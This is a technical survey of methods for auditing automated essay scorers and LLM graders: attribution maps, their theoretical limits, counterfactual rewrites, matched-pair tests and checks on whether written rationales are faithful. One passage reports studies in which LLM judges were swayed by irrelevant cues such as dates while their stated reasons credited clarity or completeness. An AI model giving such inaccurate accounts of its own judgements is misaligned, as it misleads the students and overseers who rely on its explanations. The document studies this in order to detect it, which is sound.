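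A deeper problem with the design is that a language model may well be able to answer from memory that photosynthesis happens in leaves, without using the science text. A faithful map would then give the science text little credit, and the benchmark would count this as an error. Bastings and colleagues avoided the problem by training a second model without the cue and confirming that it could only guess. A similar control here would be to ask the question without the science text and keep only the passages for which the model then fails.

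Sun published two frameworks for evaluating highlighted explanations, one in 2025 and another in 2026 that focuses on how language models use the text they are given. The 2025 framework covers highlights of single tokens, pairs of tokens that interact, and longer spans that interact. In one of Sun's examples, a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence, and the name "Rodney" appears in both. Highlighting "Rodney" in the evidence shows less than linking it to "Rodney" in the claim, because the match between the two supports the answer. Essay graders make similar judgements, such as whether an example in the third paragraph supports a claim in the first. A map that colours individual words can't show that link, even if it colours both passages.

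### What an attribution cannot determine

An auditor may not be able to answer their question even with perfectly calculated attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. It is linear, in this sense, if each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect when the model is a sum of separate feature effects.

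Two scorers can produce the same heat map for an essay but respond differently when the student edits it. Suppose scorer A adds 0.1 points for every linking word, while scorer B adds 0.2 for each of the first three and subtracts 0.2 for each one after that, to penalise overuse. An essay with four linking words gains 0.4 points from A and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from B. The four words are interchangeable under each scorer, so each word has a Shapley value of 0.1 under both, and the heat maps are the same. But a fifth linking word would raise A's score by 0.1 and lower B's by 0.2, so the maps can't show whether the student should add one.

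The theorem says that such pairs exist for any behaviour near the input that the auditor might want to distinguish, such as rising and falling. Suppose the auditor adopts some rule for reading attributions, for example that a positive value means more of the feature would raise the score. The rule's sensitivity is how often it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is how often it correctly reports that it is absent, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

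$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 without looking at the map, so no rule can guarantee to do better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, including those made by joining straight-line pieces. This class covers neural networks of reasonable size. The proof also assumes that the input varies continuously and that the baseline differs from the essay by more than the change the auditor is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues say the argument extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. The proof doesn't apply to a purely linear model, whose attributions do reveal its behaviour.

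The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained scorers are a small and perhaps well-behaved subset of all possible networks. To test whether the problem also occurs in practice, the researchers trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then used attributions to predict whether a small change in one feature would raise or lower the output, or noticeably affect it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. The study included no text, and changing a pixel's brightness by a tenth of its range has no close equivalent for a word.

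People use Shapley values to predict the effect of a change, though a defender could also say that this was never their purpose. On this view, they divide the credit for a score already given, and 0.1 points per linking word is a fair division under both scorers. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. An auditor makes the same inference by concluding that a scorer doesn't rely on linking words because their colours are faint.

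The theorem also doesn't contradict the planted-cue results, in which integrated gradients often ranked the right word first. In those experiments, the researchers made sure that one word dominated the output and asked only which word it was. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model, but a method may still work on the kinds of model and cue on which it has been tested.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the model's input and recording its output. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, provided that its output can't change too abruptly. At 20 milliseconds each, that takes under seven minutes. Checking a particular linking word takes far fewer evaluations. Scoring 200 essays with and without a fifth "however" takes 400 evaluations,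 or eight seconds, and distinguishes scorer A from scorer B.

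## Confirming a suspected cue by rewriting the essay

Scoring essays with and without an extra "however" tests one word. An auditor who sees green on "however", "moreover" and "in conclusion" usually suspects something broader, namely that the scorer rewards linking phrases in general. Testing a property like this takes counterfactual essays, which are copies of real essays with one property changed and the rest kept as constant as possible. If $x_i$ is essay i, $x_i'$ is its altered copy and F is the score, the average effect over n essays is

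$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x_i') - F(x_i)\big]$$

Comparing each essay with its own rewrite prevents differences between students from distorting the result. A careful rewrite also remains readable, unlike an essay with its highest-attribution words deleted.

### Eight changes to the same essays

Wang and colleagues based their changes to the essays, including the word swaps and shuffled sentences described above, on scoring rubrics. They found three concepts in the rubrics of all four English tests they examined (IELTS, TOEFL iBT, TOEIC and PTE Academic) and of the ELLIPSE dataset: conventions and accuracy (spelling, punctuation and grammar), language complexity (the range of vocabulary and sentence structure), and organisation and development (logical order, paragraphing and the links between ideas).

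Four changes tested conventions. GPT-4 Turbo corrected all the errors in one copy of each essay. In other copies, software misspelled 30 per cent of the words in half the sentences, added subject–verb agreement errors to half the sentences, or swapped words. For complexity, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the corrected essays in more advanced or plainer language. Two kinds of sentence shuffling tested organisation.

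The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the 1,100 TOEFL essays. It omits the changes in word and sentence order. The confidence intervals extend less than 0.05 points either side of the average.

| Scorer | Errors corrected | Words misspelled | Agreement errors | More complex language | Simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +1.03 | −0.92 | −0.22 | +0.42 | −0.69 |
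| RoBERTa | +0.99 | −0.79 | −0.45 | +0.24 | −0.35 |
| DeBERTa | +0.99 | −0.92 | −0.35 | +0.33 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.64 | −0.76 | −0.20 | +0.27 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +0.92 | −0.80 | −0.35 | +0.66 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3, 8B | +0.58 | −0.37 | −0.07 | +0.57 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3, 70B | +0.64 | −0.56 | −0.24 | +1.19 | −0.17 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned transformers respond to conventions and complexity but respond little to organisation. The language models responded to all three concepts, so the researchers consider these models better aligned with the rubrics, despite their lower agreement with raters. They add that example essays can improve a language model's alignment with both rubrics and raters, as fine-tuning did for GPT-3.5, but the evidence for examples is mixed. Three example essays raised GPT-4's QWK on the TOEFL essays from 0.38 to 0.48 but lowered GPT-3.5's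 from 0.41 to 0.31.

The results for complexity are also ambiguous. Llama 3 70B raised its scores by 1.19 points for more complex language, nearly a third of the scale. In the paper's printed example, GPT-4 Turbo changed the store a student planned to open into an "emporium". The TOEFL rubric asks for appropriate word choice, and a rater might not consider this appropriate. No human rater scored the rewritten essays, so the rise could reflect either writing that better meets the rubric or a bias toward difficult words. On the ELLIPSE essays, DeBERTa, which agreed best with the raters, lowered its scores by 0.08 points for complex language.

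All eight changes concern qualities that the rubrics mention, so they test whether a score moves when it should. An audit for superficial features also needs changes that should not affect the score.

The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo write comments on 200 ELLIPSE essays and their altered copies, with 25 pairs for each type of change. Three linguistics students compared the two sets of comments without seeing the essays. By majority vote, they identified the altered essay in every pair with more complex language and in 72 per cent of pairs with corrected errors, but in only 20 per cent of pairs with sentences shuffled across the essay. GPT-4 Turbo had often criticised the organisation of both versions.

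### One edit, several changes

A rewrite almost always changes more than the auditor intended. Wang and colleagues checked for this with seven measures, including word count, sentence length, rarity of vocabulary and errors per word. The simplified TOEFL essays were shorter by about one standard deviation in word count, so part of the 0.69-point drop in BERT's scores may be due to length rather than simpler language.

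Correcting errors lowered the measured rarity of the vocabulary by 1.5 standard deviations, although the paper describes vocabulary as almost untouched. Misspellings probably caused this, because software that counts word frequencies treats a misspelled common word as a rare one. Correcting a misspelling such as "affensive" can also reduce the number of tokens, so more of a long essay's ending may fit within BERT's input limit.

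The misspelling software had side effects too. In the paper's example, it changed "this" to "these" and "high" to "highest", which a reader would take for grammar mistakes. Replacing words with synonyms is no safer. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested several kinds of edit to student answers and found that synonym substitution reduced the reliability of a language model's grading the most. Some substitutions changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so a lower mark may have been correct.

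One precaution is to restrict what the rewriter changes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) instructs a language model to find the words and sentences that led to the essay's original language score, then edit those and keep the length similar. Another precaution is to have people check the result. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) used Llama 3.3 to worsen 26 good answers from a Taiwanese test of academic English on one rubric criterion at a time, keeping the length within 10 per cent. Two trained raters compared each of the 104 altered answers with its original, and both correctly named the criterion every time.

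Huang and colleagues point out that this shows raters can recognise the intended change, but doesn't rule out other changes. In one of their examples, the misspelled version had also lost some capital letters. The raters knew that exactly one criterion had got worse, so they could easily ignore other changes. A stricter check would be to have them score every criterion in both versions without telling them what to look for.

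Even an edit that changes only the suspected property may not show whether the scorer treats that property separately from others. Huang and colleagues used their pairs to find, inside 25 small language models, the pattern of internal activity that separates good from bad on each criterion, such as grammar. They then added these patterns to the models' activity during grading. Adding the pattern for the criterion they had worsened raised the score by only 0.007 points more than adding the pattern for a different one. The models had no training in following instructions and agreed only modestly with raters (the median correlation was 0.41), so they are poor stand-ins for a working scorer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a scorer assesses grammar separately just because bad grammar lowers its scores, since it may respond in much the same way to any kind of damage.

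### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel some of the unintended changes. They studied reward models, which score a language model's replies and, like essay scorers, take in text and output a number. GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, tended to fix typing errors even when told to change nothing else. The remedy is to rewrite the text a second time to undo the intended change, and then compare the two rewrites with each other. Let R(x, 1) be a rewrite of x that has the property and R(x, 0) one that lacks it. For an essay that starts without the property, the estimated effect is

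$$\delta_i = F\big(R(x_i,1)\big) - F\big(R(R(x_i,1),0)\big)$$

Suppose an essay scores 3.0 (the numbers here are invented). The rewriter adds linking phrases and also fixes the spelling, and the score rises to 3.6. When asked to remove the phrases, it leaves the spelling fixed, and the score drops to 3.5. Comparing the first rewrite with the original suggests that linking phrases add 0.6 points. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them excludes the effect of the spelling fixes and gives 0.1 points.

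Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by estimating how starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter, affected the score. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. With a single rewrite, starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score, and the apparent penalty grew as they added more errors. With two rewrites, the estimated effect stayed near zero.

The method is guaranteed to work only if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the property. Linking phrases violate the first condition because adding them lengthens the essay and removing them shortens it. An auditor can control for length by making another copy with the same number of neutral words added.

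### Tests on newer graders

The grader in *Measuring What Matters – or What's Convenient?* uses GPT-5 models to judge features of an answer and a regression to turn those judgements into a score from 1 to 5. The answers average 54 words and explain what a student would do in a described situation. The test measures skills such as collaboration, so spelling and style shouldn't affect the score. The researchers altered 545 answers and rescored them.

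| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence restating the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 |
| Rewritten at a lower reading level (US grade 3.2 instead of 10.5) | 2.89 |
| Rewritten at a higher reading level (US grade 13.2) | 3.22 |
| Matched with a different question on the same skill | 2.38 |
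| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Restating the scenario made the answers 77 per cent longer without raising the average score. That is strong evidence against a simple reward for length, especially since the off-topic answers show that the score can fall sharply when it should. Repeated answers lost points here, whereas Ravindran and Choi found that duplicating essays inflated scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

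The researchers call the effect of reading level very small or negligible for differences of up to about six grades, but the average score rises by 0.33 points between the simplest and most difficult versions. Some of this difference may be due to content lost from the simplest versions, which averaged only 42 words. The stock phrase is also ambiguous, because promising to be respectful is arguably part of a good answer. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only this system.

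Writing style mattered much more in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), where a Llama model and a Qwen model graded essays on a ten-point scale. Informal language lowered scores by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, non-native phrasing by 1.35 and 0.90, and grammar errors by 0.60 and 0.30. Whether these losses are a bias depends on the rubric, since many rubrics ask for a formal style and correct grammar.

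The paper also gives a standardised effect size of 4.25 for Llama's penalty for informal language and calls this rare in behavioural research. This figure is the difference in scores divided by the standard deviation, and it is so large partly because the standard deviation must have been only about 0.45 points. For an audit, the difference in points is more useful because it is what a student gains or loses.

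### Length in markers of spoken English

Length is hard to change without changing content, so an alternative is to check whether a scorer's marks follow length more closely than human marks do. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) used this approach in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*. They studied speech, but one of their automatic markers processes a transcript much as an essay scorer processes an essay.

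The data are recordings of English learners answering questions, with human scores from 1 to 6. The researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on automatic transcripts and wav2vec 2.0, an audio model, on the recordings. They also tested Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that received the transcripts but was not trained on the task. The suspected shortcuts were word count for the text marker and speaking time for the audio marker. The table shows rank correlations.

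| Source of the marks | With human marks | With word count | With speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1 | 0.659 | 0.450 |
| ModernBERT | 0.761 | 0.874 | – |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.612 | 0.780 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.755 | 0.733 | – |

Gao and colleagues treat a correlation well above the raters' as a sign of over-reliance. To reduce it, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = -\rho(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda\,\rho(\hat{y}, z)$$

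Here ρ is the rank correlation over a batch of answers, $\hat{y}$ represents the marker's scores, y the human marks, and z the word count or speaking time. Minimising L trains the marker to agree with raters and, if λ is above 0, discourages it from following length. Ranks change in jumps, which training can't use, so the researchers replaced them with a smooth approximation. The penalty needs only the outputs and a measured length, so it works even though neither marker receives length as a separate input.

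ModernBERT's correlation with word count fell to the raters' level at a λ of about 0.13, where the paper describes its accuracy as still competitive. wav2vec 2.0's correlation with speaking time reached the raters' level at about 0.17, with a moderate loss of accuracy. Beyond these points, accuracy fell more steeply. Gao and colleagues suggest that a test provider might accept that loss to discourage candidates from talking just to fill time. The penalty seems to have been specific to length, because the models' correlation with the speech recogniser's confidence stayed largely stable until λ was high.

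If an automated marker's scores correlate more strongly with length than the raters' marks do, that is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks. Suppose each human mark equals the marker's prediction plus an error unrelated to length. Human marks should then correlate with word count at about 0.761 × 0.874 = 0.67, and the actual correlation is 0.659. For the audio marker and speaking time, the same calculation gives 0.43, and the actual correlation is 0.450. So the gap between marker and raters is roughly what we would expect if the marker gives length the weight that best predicts human marks but doesn't capture other things that raters hear.

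That would not reassure a test provider much, because candidates could still exploit the weight on length. Qwen2.5-72B's scores also agree with raters' scores almost as well as ModernBERT's do, while following word count less closely. But these correlations don't show how much a candidate would gain by repeating an answer. Measuring that would require repeating the answers and scoring them again, which Gao and colleagues don't report doing.

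### A matched-pair test

For a cue in an essay scorer, a full test could run as follows:

1. Choose the cue from the attribution maps, and decide before any rescoring how small an effect is too small to matter. On a scale from 1 to 6, this might be 0.1 points.
2. Draw 200 essays from outside the scorer's training set, covering the whole range of scores.
3. Write three altered copies of each essay. One adds the cue, one adds the same number of neutral words, and one makes a change that should lower the score.
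4. Have raters mark 100 of the original essays and their copies with the cue, without telling them the purpose. No rater should mark both versions of an essay, and each rater should mark equal numbers of originals and copies.
5. Rescore every version and calculate the average change with its confidence interval.

If the changes in score have a standard deviation s, the 95 per cent interval is

$$\bar{\Delta} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

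With s = 0.4 and 200 essays, the interval extends 0.055 points either side. The auditor should use the scores before rounding here too.

Suppose the maps highlight linking phrases. In one copy of each essay, the auditor adds three linking phrases where they fit the logic. In a second copy, the auditor adds neutral expressions such as "these days". In a third, the auditor replaces the student's supporting reasons with equally long passages from essays on another topic. The numbers in this table are invented.

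| Change | Scored by | Average change | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking phrases added | Scorer | +0.31 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| Neutral words added | Scorer | +0.08 | 0.35 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Reasons replaced | Scorer | −0.90 | 0.80 | −1.01 to −0.79 |
| Linking phrases added | Raters | +0.02 | 0.70 | −0.12 to 0.16 |

The neutral words account for about 0.08 of the 0.31 points, which leaves 0.23 for the linking phrases. To calculate an interval for that figure, the auditor subtracts each essay's change with neutral words from its change with linking phrases, then applies the formula to the differences. If their standard deviation is 0.42, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.29, so the effect is clearly larger than 0.1 points.

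The raters' average barely changed, but their interval is wide because different people marked the two versions. A deserved rise of 0.1 points is still possible, but one of 0.31 is very unlikely, so the scorer gives linking phrases more credit than the rubric justifies. Narrowing the raters' interval to 0.1 points either side would take about 190 pairs.

The copies with replaced reasons are the positive control, and they matter most when the cue seems to have no effect. If replacing the reasons also barely changed the scores, a small change for linking phrases would show only that the scores hardly respond to anything. If replacing the reasons does change the scores and the whole interval for the cue lies between −0.1 and +0.1, the auditor can reasonably drop the suspicion. An interval from −0.05 to 0.25 also includes zero, but it extends past +0.1, so the test needs more essays.

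An average can also hide opposite effects, since added linking phrases may raise some essays' scores but lower those of essays that already overuse them. The auditor should therefore plot each essay's score change against the number of linking phrases it already contained. The auditor should also remove linking phrases from essays that have many, because Reber and colleagues found that adding a property and removing it can have quite different effects. Adding phrases shows how much a coached student could gain, while removing them shows how far the marks already awarded depend on the cue.

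## When a language model grades: attributions compared with its written reasons

The matched-pair test needs only scores, so an auditor can also run it on a language model that grades from an instruction. Unlike a fine-tuned scorer, this grader writes its score as text, and its input contains the instruction, the rubric and sometimes graded examples as well as the essay. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the auditor usually can't see the weights. The model will also write a reason for the mark when asked, such as "The essay makes a clear claim but offers little evidence". This reason is also generated text, so it needs testing, just as a heat map does, before a teacher treats it as an account of how the model arrived at the mark.

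### Attributing a generated score

An attribution method needs a number to explain. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, use the log-probability of the whole generated answer. If the model wrote the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in response to the input x, this is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum has one term for a score of "4" and perhaps a hundred for a written comment, so the same method can explain both. The auditor can attribute the sum with gradients, LIME or deletion. Deletion, one of the methods that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes, needs no gradients, but it does need the probabilities to compute the sum.

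As with a classifier, the probability of one mark doesn't show whether an edit helps or harms the essay, so the expected score is a better target for attribution. Huang and colleagues compute it from the logits of the digits from 0 to the top mark, ignoring all other tokens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to "3", 0.45 to "4", 0.15 to "5" and 0.10 to tokens that aren't marks. Dividing the first three by 0.90 gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, for an expected score of 3.83. Attributions of the expected score are in points. On ASAP prompt 1, where marks go up to 12, a first token of "1" could begin 10, 11 or 12, so the auditor would have to calculate the probability of each complete mark.

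Researchers disagree about whether integrated gradients works on large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that it performs poorly, because most of the straight line from an all-zero baseline to the text consists of inputs unlike anything in the training data. Language models also tend to attend heavily to the first few tokens, whatever they are, and the attributions were concentrated there and decayed roughly exponentially along the text. *GrAInS* (2025) compared integrated gradients with plain gradients and an averaged version of them, and found integrated gradients the most reliable. Keeping the instruction unchanged in the baseline may avoid part of the problem, because the first tokens then receive no credit. Testing with a planted cue would show whether that is enough for a particular grader.

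### What a written reason can show

A comment that the model writes after the mark cannot have influenced the mark. If the model writes the comment first, it may affect the mark but can still omit what mattered most.

Several recent studies test for such omissions by changing a cue that should not matter and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), language models compared pairs of answers that carried invented labels, such as a date of 2025 or 1950. On LitBench, a creative writing dataset, swapping the dates shifted verdicts towards the text with the newer date, by 16 per cent for GPT-4o and 4 per cent for Gemini. The explanations never mentioned the labels, in any dataset, model or condition, and instead attributed the verdicts to qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that models did acknowledge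 such cues, but only rarely, even when their verdicts changed sharply.

These judges chose between answers rather than marking essays against a rubric, and the cues were labels attached to the text. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a wider set of tests that also covers wordiness and a confident tone, which are closer to an essay auditor's concerns. The tests keep the text fixed while hiding the cue, reversing it or replacing it with a placebo, and record changes in both the ranking and the explanation.

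An auditor can collect the same evidence from a matched-pair test by saving the comments along with the scores. Suppose adding linking phrases raises the mark by 0.3 points. If the comments on the altered copies praise "stronger evidence" although the evidence is unchanged, they are unfaithful. Comments that praise the transitions would at least name the property that changed.

Most evaluations of written rationales for essay scores measure something other than faithfulness. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) used cosine similarity to compare the two groups' rationales. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) trained a smaller model on a larger model's output to score essays and write rationales, then had GPT-4o compare 1,000 of its rationales with the larger model's. GPT-4o judged 66.7 per cent of the smaller model's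 rationales to be at least as accurate as the larger model's. Both comparisons are closer to tests of plausibility than of faithfulness.

### Whether the reason and the mark draw on the same words

Admoni and colleagues compare attributions for a model's answer with attributions for its explanation. They gave multiple-choice questions to two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model chose an answer and then wrote five explanations of it. The researchers computed how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to each explanation, ranked the words both ways, and calculated the rank correlation:

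$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here m is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between word i's two ranks. If two rankings of five words differ only in that the top two words are swapped, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

Over more than 85,000 answers, the average correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22 with LIME, depending on the model and dataset, and between 0.39 and 0.46 with a version of integrated gradients. An auditor could therefore describe the same models' explanations as nearly unrelated to their answers or as moderately consistent with them, depending on the attribution method.

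LIME and integrated gradients also disagree about which explanations are good. Admoni and colleagues report that the two methods chose the same best explanation out of five in about 20 per cent of cases and shared about 60 per cent of their top three. Two random rankings of five items would agree about as often, though the researchers call this moderate agreement. Training the models to prefer explanations with a high correlation raised the correlation, from 0.18 to 0.21 in one typical case, with little effect on accuracy. The gains largely disappeared when the researchers measured them with a different attribution method from the one used in training.

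A high correlation would not prove an explanation true either, because the method compares which words influenced the mark and the explanation without checking what the explanation claims. Suppose "plethora" contributes most both to an essay's mark and to a comment that reads "The writer supports the claim with strong evidence". The correlation would be high because the same word drove both outputs, but the comment would give a false reason for the mark.

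### Ten influential sentences, chosen in two ways

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) directly compares attributions with the evidence language models themselves chose. The study scored classroom transcripts, not essays, but both tasks involve applying a rubric to a long text. The transcripts cover 6,005 segments of elementary mathematics lessons, each 15 minutes long. One expert had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each segment from 1 to 7. The researchers used 4,775 segments for training and 1,230 for testing.

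They fine-tuned eight transformers from the BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families, which encoded each sentence separately and combined the results into one score. SHAP then divided that score among the sentences. They also prompted nine open language models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen families, including one example transcript for each possible score. In a separate request, they asked each language model to list by number the ten sentences that had most influenced the score.

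None of these scorers predicted the expert's ratings well. Giving every segment the average rating produces a mean squared error of 1.35. The best fine-tuned model, DeBERTa V3 large, had an error of 1.31, so it accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in the expert's ratings. The best language model, Mistral Small, had an error of 1.78. The attributions therefore explain scores that agree poorly with the expert's judgement, although they could still be faithful to the scorers.

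SHAP and the language models selected very different sentences. The average overlap (the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.085, or one to two shared sentences out of ten. The rank correlation was 0.06. The teacher's sentences made up 74 per cent of SHAP's selections and 80 per cent of the language models', compared with 70 per cent of all the sentences.

The researchers then removed each scorer's ten sentences one at a time, in order, and rescored the transcript after each removal. The table shows the total fall in score for the six models they studied most closely. For random sentences of similar length, it shows ten times the average change per removal. The last column is the fall for the chosen sentences minus the random fall, divided by the standard deviation of that model's scores.

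| Scorer | Sentences chosen by | Chosen sentences removed | Random sentences removed | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.39 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

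Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful. The average falls in score hardly support this, at 0.18 points for all eight fine-tuned models and 0.17 for all nine language models. But the fine-tuned models gave nearly every segment a score close to 4, so a fall of 0.2 points is large for them, and SHAP does better when the falls are measured relative to the spread of each model's scores. The sentence rankings also favour SHAP. BERT large's score fell most when the top-ranked sentence was removed, as it should if the ranking is right, whereas Qwen's fell by 0.03 after the first removal and by 0.14 after the tenth.

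Part of the language models' poor results may come from how the researchers averaged the changes in score. They asked the models to list the sentences that most influenced the score, in either direction. In a low-scoring segment, these may be examples of bad feedback, and removing them should raise the score. If the score rises by 0.3 there and falls by 0.3 in a high-scoring segment, the average change is 0 even though both lists were right. It would have been safer to report low-scoring and high-scoring segments separately.

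### What the cross-model runs settle

The SHAP rankings all come from fine-tuned transformers and the self-chosen lists all come from language models, so a difference between them could be due to the type of explanation or the type of scorer. To separate these effects, Bueno and colleagues removed the sentences chosen for one kind of model and rescored the transcript with the other kind.

| Scorer | Fall with its own ten sentences removed | Fall with sentences from three models of the other kind removed |
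|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 0.329 | 0.019 to 0.022 |
| ALBERT base | 0.219 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | 0.049 | 0.003 to 0.007 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.388 | 1.280 to 1.435 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 | −0.567, 0.102 and 0.133 |
| Mistral Small | 0.033 | −0.163, 0.034 and 0.049 |

Deleting the words that the language models listed changed the fine-tuned scorers' scores far less than deleting the words SHAP ranked highest, and for BERT large, even less than deleting random words. This is a good reason not to ask a chatbot to explain another program's score, but it doesn't show that the lists misrepresent how the language models that wrote them grade essays.

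Removing the sentences that SHAP had picked for other models lowered Qwen's score by more than a point, over three times as much as removing the sentences on Qwen's own list. If the figure is sound, Qwen's list missed much of what its score depended on. But most of the drop came with the first deletion, and the three SHAP rankings had almost the same effect despite coming from different models. A difference in how the software prepared the transcripts might cause such a drop, and the paper doesn't report random deletions for these runs, which could rule that out. With Llama and Mistral Small, the SHAP rankings gave no consistent advantage, and deletions based on one of the three raised the score.

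The cross-model runs therefore leave the confound partly in place. Removing it would require comparing each language model's list with attributions for that same model. Scoring a 200-sentence transcript with each sentence left out in turn takes 201 passes, so 200 such transcripts would need about 40,000. The request for the list should also change, because it presented the score as an expert's, so the model was explaining someone else's judgement.

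### Criterion marks and subtraits as explanations

A grader can also explain an overall mark by giving separate marks for each rubric criterion and citing passages as evidence. *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) examined whether such explanations are connected to the scores. It studied human graders, using 400 assessments in which ten tutors marked 100 stories by secondary school students. Each assessment included marks on ten criteria, for a maximum total of 40, and highlighted passages linked to the criteria.

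The researchers defined a score that they could rebuild from the explanation alone. If a tutor gave m out of M marks for criterion r and linked the set of passages S to it, the criterion's support is

$$p_r = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{m}{M}$$

or 0 if there are no passages. The rebuilt score is 40 times a weighted average of these values. Removing important criteria lowered it a great deal, by an average of 34 per cent for Description and 23 per cent for Theme Depth, while removing passages had little effect. Talsania and colleagues conclude that the criteria carry the explanation and that the cited passages may be mostly justifications after the fact.

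The second part of this conclusion follows from the formula, whatever the tutors did. Every term in the sum is the same, so $p_r$ equals m/M however many passages there are. If a tutor gives 3 out of 4 for Creativity and cites five passages, the support is 0.75 and stays there until all five are deleted. The tutors' actual marks also stay fixed throughout, as the researchers acknowledge, so the study can't show what caused them. In a more informative separate regression, the number of passages cited for each criterion explained only 16 per cent of the variation in total marks, although tutors presumably cite passages for faults as well as merits.

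Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues (2025) at the testing company Pearson split each of two traits into four subtraits in *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation*. Purpose and Organization, for example, became introduction, paragraph organisation, transitions and conclusion. Four experts marked 225 responses from middle school students, with two readings of each response, and GPT-4o mini scored every subtrait ten times using a prompt without examples.

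On the subtraits, the experts agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.38 to 0.68, and the model agreed with them at 0.28 to 0.49. When asked to quote the text that supported each score, the model tended to quote too much. For one essay with no conclusion, the human marker highlighted nothing, while the model returned every paragraph as evidence about the conclusion.

The average of a trait's subtrait scores correlated well with the trait score (0.72 and 0.77), but human markers gave both sets of scores. Andrade-Lotero and colleagues leave explaining trait scores with subtraits to future work. If one model gives the trait score and another gives the subtrait scores, a low subtrait score for the conclusion is a separate judgment of the essay and may not have affected the trait score.

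The connection between the component ratings and the overall score is secure only if the overall score is calculated from the components. Huang and colleagues give the example of the Duolingo English Test, where a language model's rating can affect the total only through the component it belongs to. The explanation is then faithful at the component level, but each component's rating still needs its own audit. There is no such assurance when a model produces all the marks itself. Huang and colleagues found that different criteria had nearly interchangeable effects, including in the seven models that agreed best with human raters, and that the internal pattern for spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect on the marks. They note that human raters also let an overall impression influence separate marks, so the models may have learned this from people.

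### Auditing a closed model

With a closed model, the auditor can only send text and read the reply, and sometimes the probabilities of the top few tokens. The auditor can't use gradients or attention weights, or change the model's internal activity, but can delete or rewrite parts of the essay and score it again. Shapley values and LIME work here because they combine the results of many deletions.

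The replies can also vary between runs. When GPT-4o mini scored the same response twice in Pearson's study, the two scores differed by an average of 0.13 to 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 3. If a response is scored only once before an edit and once after it, any difference may be due to this variation alone.

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) deal with the noise by comparing sets of replies. They replace a word with one of its nearest neighbours in meaning, collect many replies to both versions, and measure whether the two sets differ more than repeated replies to the original do. They demonstrate the method mainly on examples, including a request for legal advice where the reply depended on the person's name. The method measures how much the replies changed, but not whether they became more favourable. For a grader, the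 auditor can find that out by comparing the average scores.

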